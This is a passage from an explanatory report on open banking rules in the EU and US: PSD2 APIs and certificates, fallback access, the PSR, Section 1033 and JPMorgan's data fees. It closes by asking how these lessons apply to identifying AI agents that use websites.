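The rules, which EUR-Lex publishes, have applied since September 2019. A bank can build an API for third parties or let them use its ordinary online banking with identification added. If it builds an API, it has to:

- keep the API as available and as fast as its own website, and publish quarterly statistics on both
- provide the same account information that the customer sees, except for sensitive payment data
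- offer free documentation and a place to test software, and normally give three months' notice of changes
- avoid creating obstacles, such as extra registrations or additional checks of the customer's consent

The last item limits the bank more than OAuth limits a shop, because a shop that runs its own authorization server decides what to ask on its consent page. The bank can still make Dana prove her identity, but it generally can't question her decision to use PennyPlan.

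### How a certificate identifies the third party

PennyPlan identifies itself with a qualified certificate, an electronic document from an approved issuer that ties a public key to a named company. The process works roughly like this:

1. A national regulator authorises PennyPlan and lists it in a public register.
2. PennyPlan obtains a certificate containing its authorisation number, its role (here, account information) and the regulator's name.
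3. PennyPlan's server uses the certificate when it contacts the bank. Its private key proves that the certificate is its own.
4. The bank checks the certificate and has Dana log in by the bank's usual method.
5. The bank sends the data, and PennyPlan must end the session as soon as it has what it asked for.

Of the two kinds of certificate, one secures the connection and the other seals the messages sent over it. EBA (2019) clarified that the bank chooses which kind to accept, because the bank provides the interface. It also set out how a certificate can be revoked, which matters if PennyPlan loses its authorisation.

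Unlike a Web Bot Auth signature, the certificate also shows that a regulator has examined the company and authorised it for a stated role. If PennyPlan misbehaves, the bank knows which authority to complain to.

Identification also makes a more precise rate limit possible. PennyPlan can fetch Dana's data whenever she asks, but only four times in 24 hours when she doesn't. The bank and PennyPlan can agree on a higher limit if she consents. Unlike a limit on Dana's whole account, this one restricts only the app's background requests, although the bank may have to rely on PennyPlan to tell it which requests those are.

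### A screen path with identification

Under the rules, a bank that builds an API must normally also offer a fallback. If five requests in a row go unanswered for 30 seconds each, PennyPlan can presume the API has failed and use the customers' online banking pages until the API recovers.

PayTechLaw's *Screen scraping* stresses that, unlike in the old practice, PennyPlan may not impersonate Dana and must present its certificate. Finextra's *Screen Scraping is Dead, Long Live Screen Scraping* describes this as an identification layer in front of the bank's website. PennyPlan must also tell the bank that it is using the fallback, log the data it reads, and justify itself to its regulator on request.

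PennyPlan's software reads the same pages a scraper would, but the bank knows whose software it is. Scrapers were therefore anonymous because of how they logged in, not because they read web pages.

The fallback does not give the bank everything an API would, however.

| | Scraping with Dana's password | Fallback through the website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the bank sees | Dana | Dana and PennyPlan | Dana and PennyPlan |
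| What PennyPlan can reach | Whatever Dana can open | Potentially whatever Dana can open | The accounts Dana has chosen |
| What keeps PennyPlan to its task | Its own promises | Legal limits and a log for the regulator | The bank sends only the permitted data |
| Whether the bank can single out PennyPlan's requests | Only by recognising its servers | Yes | Yes |

When PennyPlan uses the fallback, Dana's loans may be one click away from her current account. The law forbids PennyPlan to read them for its own purposes, but PennyPlan keeps the log that would show whether it did so. The regulator can demand that log, but the bank has no stated right to it.

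A national regulator must exempt a bank from providing the fallback if the bank's API meets the required standard and has been in wide use for at least three months, and the bank has fixed any problems with it promptly. If the API then fails to meet the standard for more than two weeks in a row, the regulator must revoke the exemption, and the bank has up to two months to provide a fallback.

A company that depends on the API could therefore wait more than ten weeks with neither path working. In 2024, someone asked the EBA about a similar case (*Revocation of ASPSP's Exemption from the Contingency Mechanism*), in which a bank's API had stopped customers from starting payments for over two weeks. Regulators have a general duty to prevent such disruption, but that does little to help a payment company that cannot take payments.

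### Whether the APIs matched the websites

Equal treatment proved hard to define. Many banks sent a third party's customers to the bank's own site to log in, much as OAuth does. A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Provides Additional Opinion* reports the EBA's view that a bank may require this redirection unless it creates "unnecessary friction" or makes logging in harder than going to the bank directly. If Dana opens her bank's app with a fingerprint but has to type a password and a code to connect PennyPlan, access through the API is harder than through the app, even if the API never breaks down.

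Availability is easier to compare, because the quarterly statistics cover both the API and the website. Small differences in these figures can matter. In a 90-day quarter, for example, a website that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for about 2 hours, while an API that worked 99.5% of the time would be down for nearly 11. The average also doesn't reflect much of the harm if the API's failures come on payday.

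The official assessment of the first years was mixed. The reasons given for a 2023 proposal to replace the rules, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2023)367*, cite an evaluation that found these services had fallen short in increasing competition. In *PSD3 and PSR published*, the law firm Matheson lists "uneven open banking performance" among the problems with PSD2. Neither description shows how often an API performed worse than the bank's own website.

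The rules also covered only payment accounts. Finextra's 2017 article predicted that companies would keep scraping savings, loans, pensions and investments unless banks offered a better API that was free or cheaper. So PennyPlan could use a certificate to reach Dana's current account and her password to reach her pension, and show both on one screen.

The replacement is the Payment Services Regulation, whose agreed text appears in the European Parliament's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026). The regulation will require banks to maintain an API, with some exceptions, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough* adds that the regulation prohibits certain obstacles outright.

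Customers will also get a dashboard showing which companies have access to their data, where they can withdraw that access and restore it. Dana could then cut off PennyPlan without changing her password. But the dashboard can list only companies the bank has identified. If PennyPlan still had her password and used it to scrape her pension, the dashboard would not show that.

The Council, which represents the EU's member states, adopted the regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation still needed Parliament's agreement at second reading. The measures apply between 18 and 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so banks are unlikely to have to offer the new dashboards before mid-2028. No one knows yet how many customers will use them to withdraw consent.

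### The American rule and JPMorgan's fees

The United States relied more on private agreements. Apps there often reach banks through data aggregators such as Plaid, which connect many apps to many banks. An aggregator and a bank can agree to use an API, but the bank can also negotiate the price.

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, is a short provision on consumers' access to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules under it only in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* says the rules cover banks and similar institutions with at least $850 million in assets, and some other companies. These companies would have to share 24 months of transactions, among other data, with customers and the third parties they authorise.

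Third parties would have duties too. Mondaq's *CFPB reopens its open banking rule for comment* explains that a customer's consent would last at most a year and that an app could use the data only as reasonably necessary for the product the customer requested. The app would need separate consent to resell the data or use it for targeted advertising.

A bank trade group sued within hours, and the CFPB's new leadership at first planned to have the rule cancelled. American Banker's *What's next in the fight over the CFPB's open banking rule?* reports that the agency changed course after JPMorgan Chase told data aggregators in July 2025 that it would charge them for customers' data. The bank planned to charge for each access to a customer's account data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Regulator Weighs Allowing Banks to Charge Data Fees* (2025). The 2024 rule would generally have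 forbidden such fees.

On 29 July, the CFPB asked the court to pause the case so that it could rewrite the rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) attributes the change partly to lobbying against the fees by aggregators and fintechs.

Banks argue that a secure API costs money to run and that the law does not forbid recovering reasonable costs. By October 2025, JPMorgan had made a deal with Plaid. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) reports that both sides cited JPMorgan's fees as an example of what would happen if the CFPB let banks charge, but disagreed about whether this was good.

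The size and structure of a fee matter to an app. Suppose PennyPlan updates Dana's account four times a day, or 1,460 times a year, and her bank charges 1 cent per request. PennyPlan would owe $14.60 a year for that one account, which is a lot for a free app. Updating once a day would reduce the fee to $3.65. If the bank couldn't stop it, PennyPlan could also go back to using her password, just as a high API price could lead ErrandPal to use the screen instead.

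The CFPB has reportedly considered a compromise that would require banks to answer a certain number of requests free before they could charge (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). With one free request a day, PennyPlan's bill for four daily updates would fall to $10.95. A large enough allowance would keep ordinary use free but still make an app pay for constant checking.

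The outcome was still undecided in late 2026. The CFPB had hoped to finish rewriting the rule by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 it opted for a full rulemaking with public comments, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). Meanwhile, a court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule, so the first deadline, in April 2026, passed without effect, according to the *Section 1033 Status Tracker*.

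By early August, the CFPB had sent a new open-banking proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026)). As of early December, there were no reports that its text had been published. In *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, Berry (2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on how the proposal treats fees.

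### How far the lesson carries to AI agents

Europe banned anonymous access and required banks to admit third parties that identified themselves. In the earlier model of an operator's earnings, the ban raises the penalty for hiding, and the requirement to admit increases the share of identified errands that succeed. PennyPlan has a good reason to show its certificate, because the bank must then let it in. ErrandPal has no assurance that the lamp shop will admit it if it identifies itself.

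Extending that duty to most websites would be difficult. Banks already have regulators who can inspect an API, compare it with the website and hear complaints. A small shop has no such regulator, and may not have the staff to build an API or answer an operator's questions when it fails. Meeting the banks' standard would cost many shops more than agents' orders bring in.

Equal access is also easier to define for a bank account than for a shop. Most current accounts contain much the same things, so a regulator can check whether the balance and transactions on the website are also in the API. A shop's site might have reviews, discount codes, a returns form and a chat window, and Dana's errand could need any of them. The shop may change these every few weeks, so a duty to give three months' notice of every change that could affect an agent would be a serious burden.

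Licensing is harder too, because AI agents do many different jobs. The label "account information" on a certificate is useful because it describes a limited job. ErrandPal might compare lamps, cancel a hotel and write to a landlord on the same day. The lamp shop would learn little about what ErrandPal was doing there from a licence broad enough to cover all of this, and requiring a separate licence for each kind of errand would make a general agent impractical.

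The European system also depends on companies having licences that regulators can revoke. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own laptop may have no company or licence. A local agent can also read a bank balance in Dana's browser after she has logged in, so its operator never contacts the bank. Rules written for companies that connect to banks fit such an agent poorly, and it isn't clear that its operator would count as an account information provider.

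In the United States, the CFPB is reconsidering who can act as a consumer's "representative" when requesting data (*Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, 2025). A broad definition might let an AI agent's operator claim access on Dana's behalf, while a narrow one might leave the agent to use the bank's website.

Even for banks, the change has been slow. The EU adopted its technical rules in 2017 and will probably not apply their replacement until 2028. The United States passed its law in 2010 and still had no enforceable rule in 2026. Agents' behavior and tools can change within months, so detailed technical requirements for them could be out of date before they take effect.

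Services could adopt some parts of the European system without a law. The lamp shop could ask ErrandPal to use its API, but accept ErrandPal's signed requests on its ordinary pages when the API is down or lacks a function. ErrandPal would then have a reason to keep signing, because an API failure would no longer stop Dana's errand. The shop could also set a stricter limit on requests ErrandPal makes in the background than on those Dana has just asked for.
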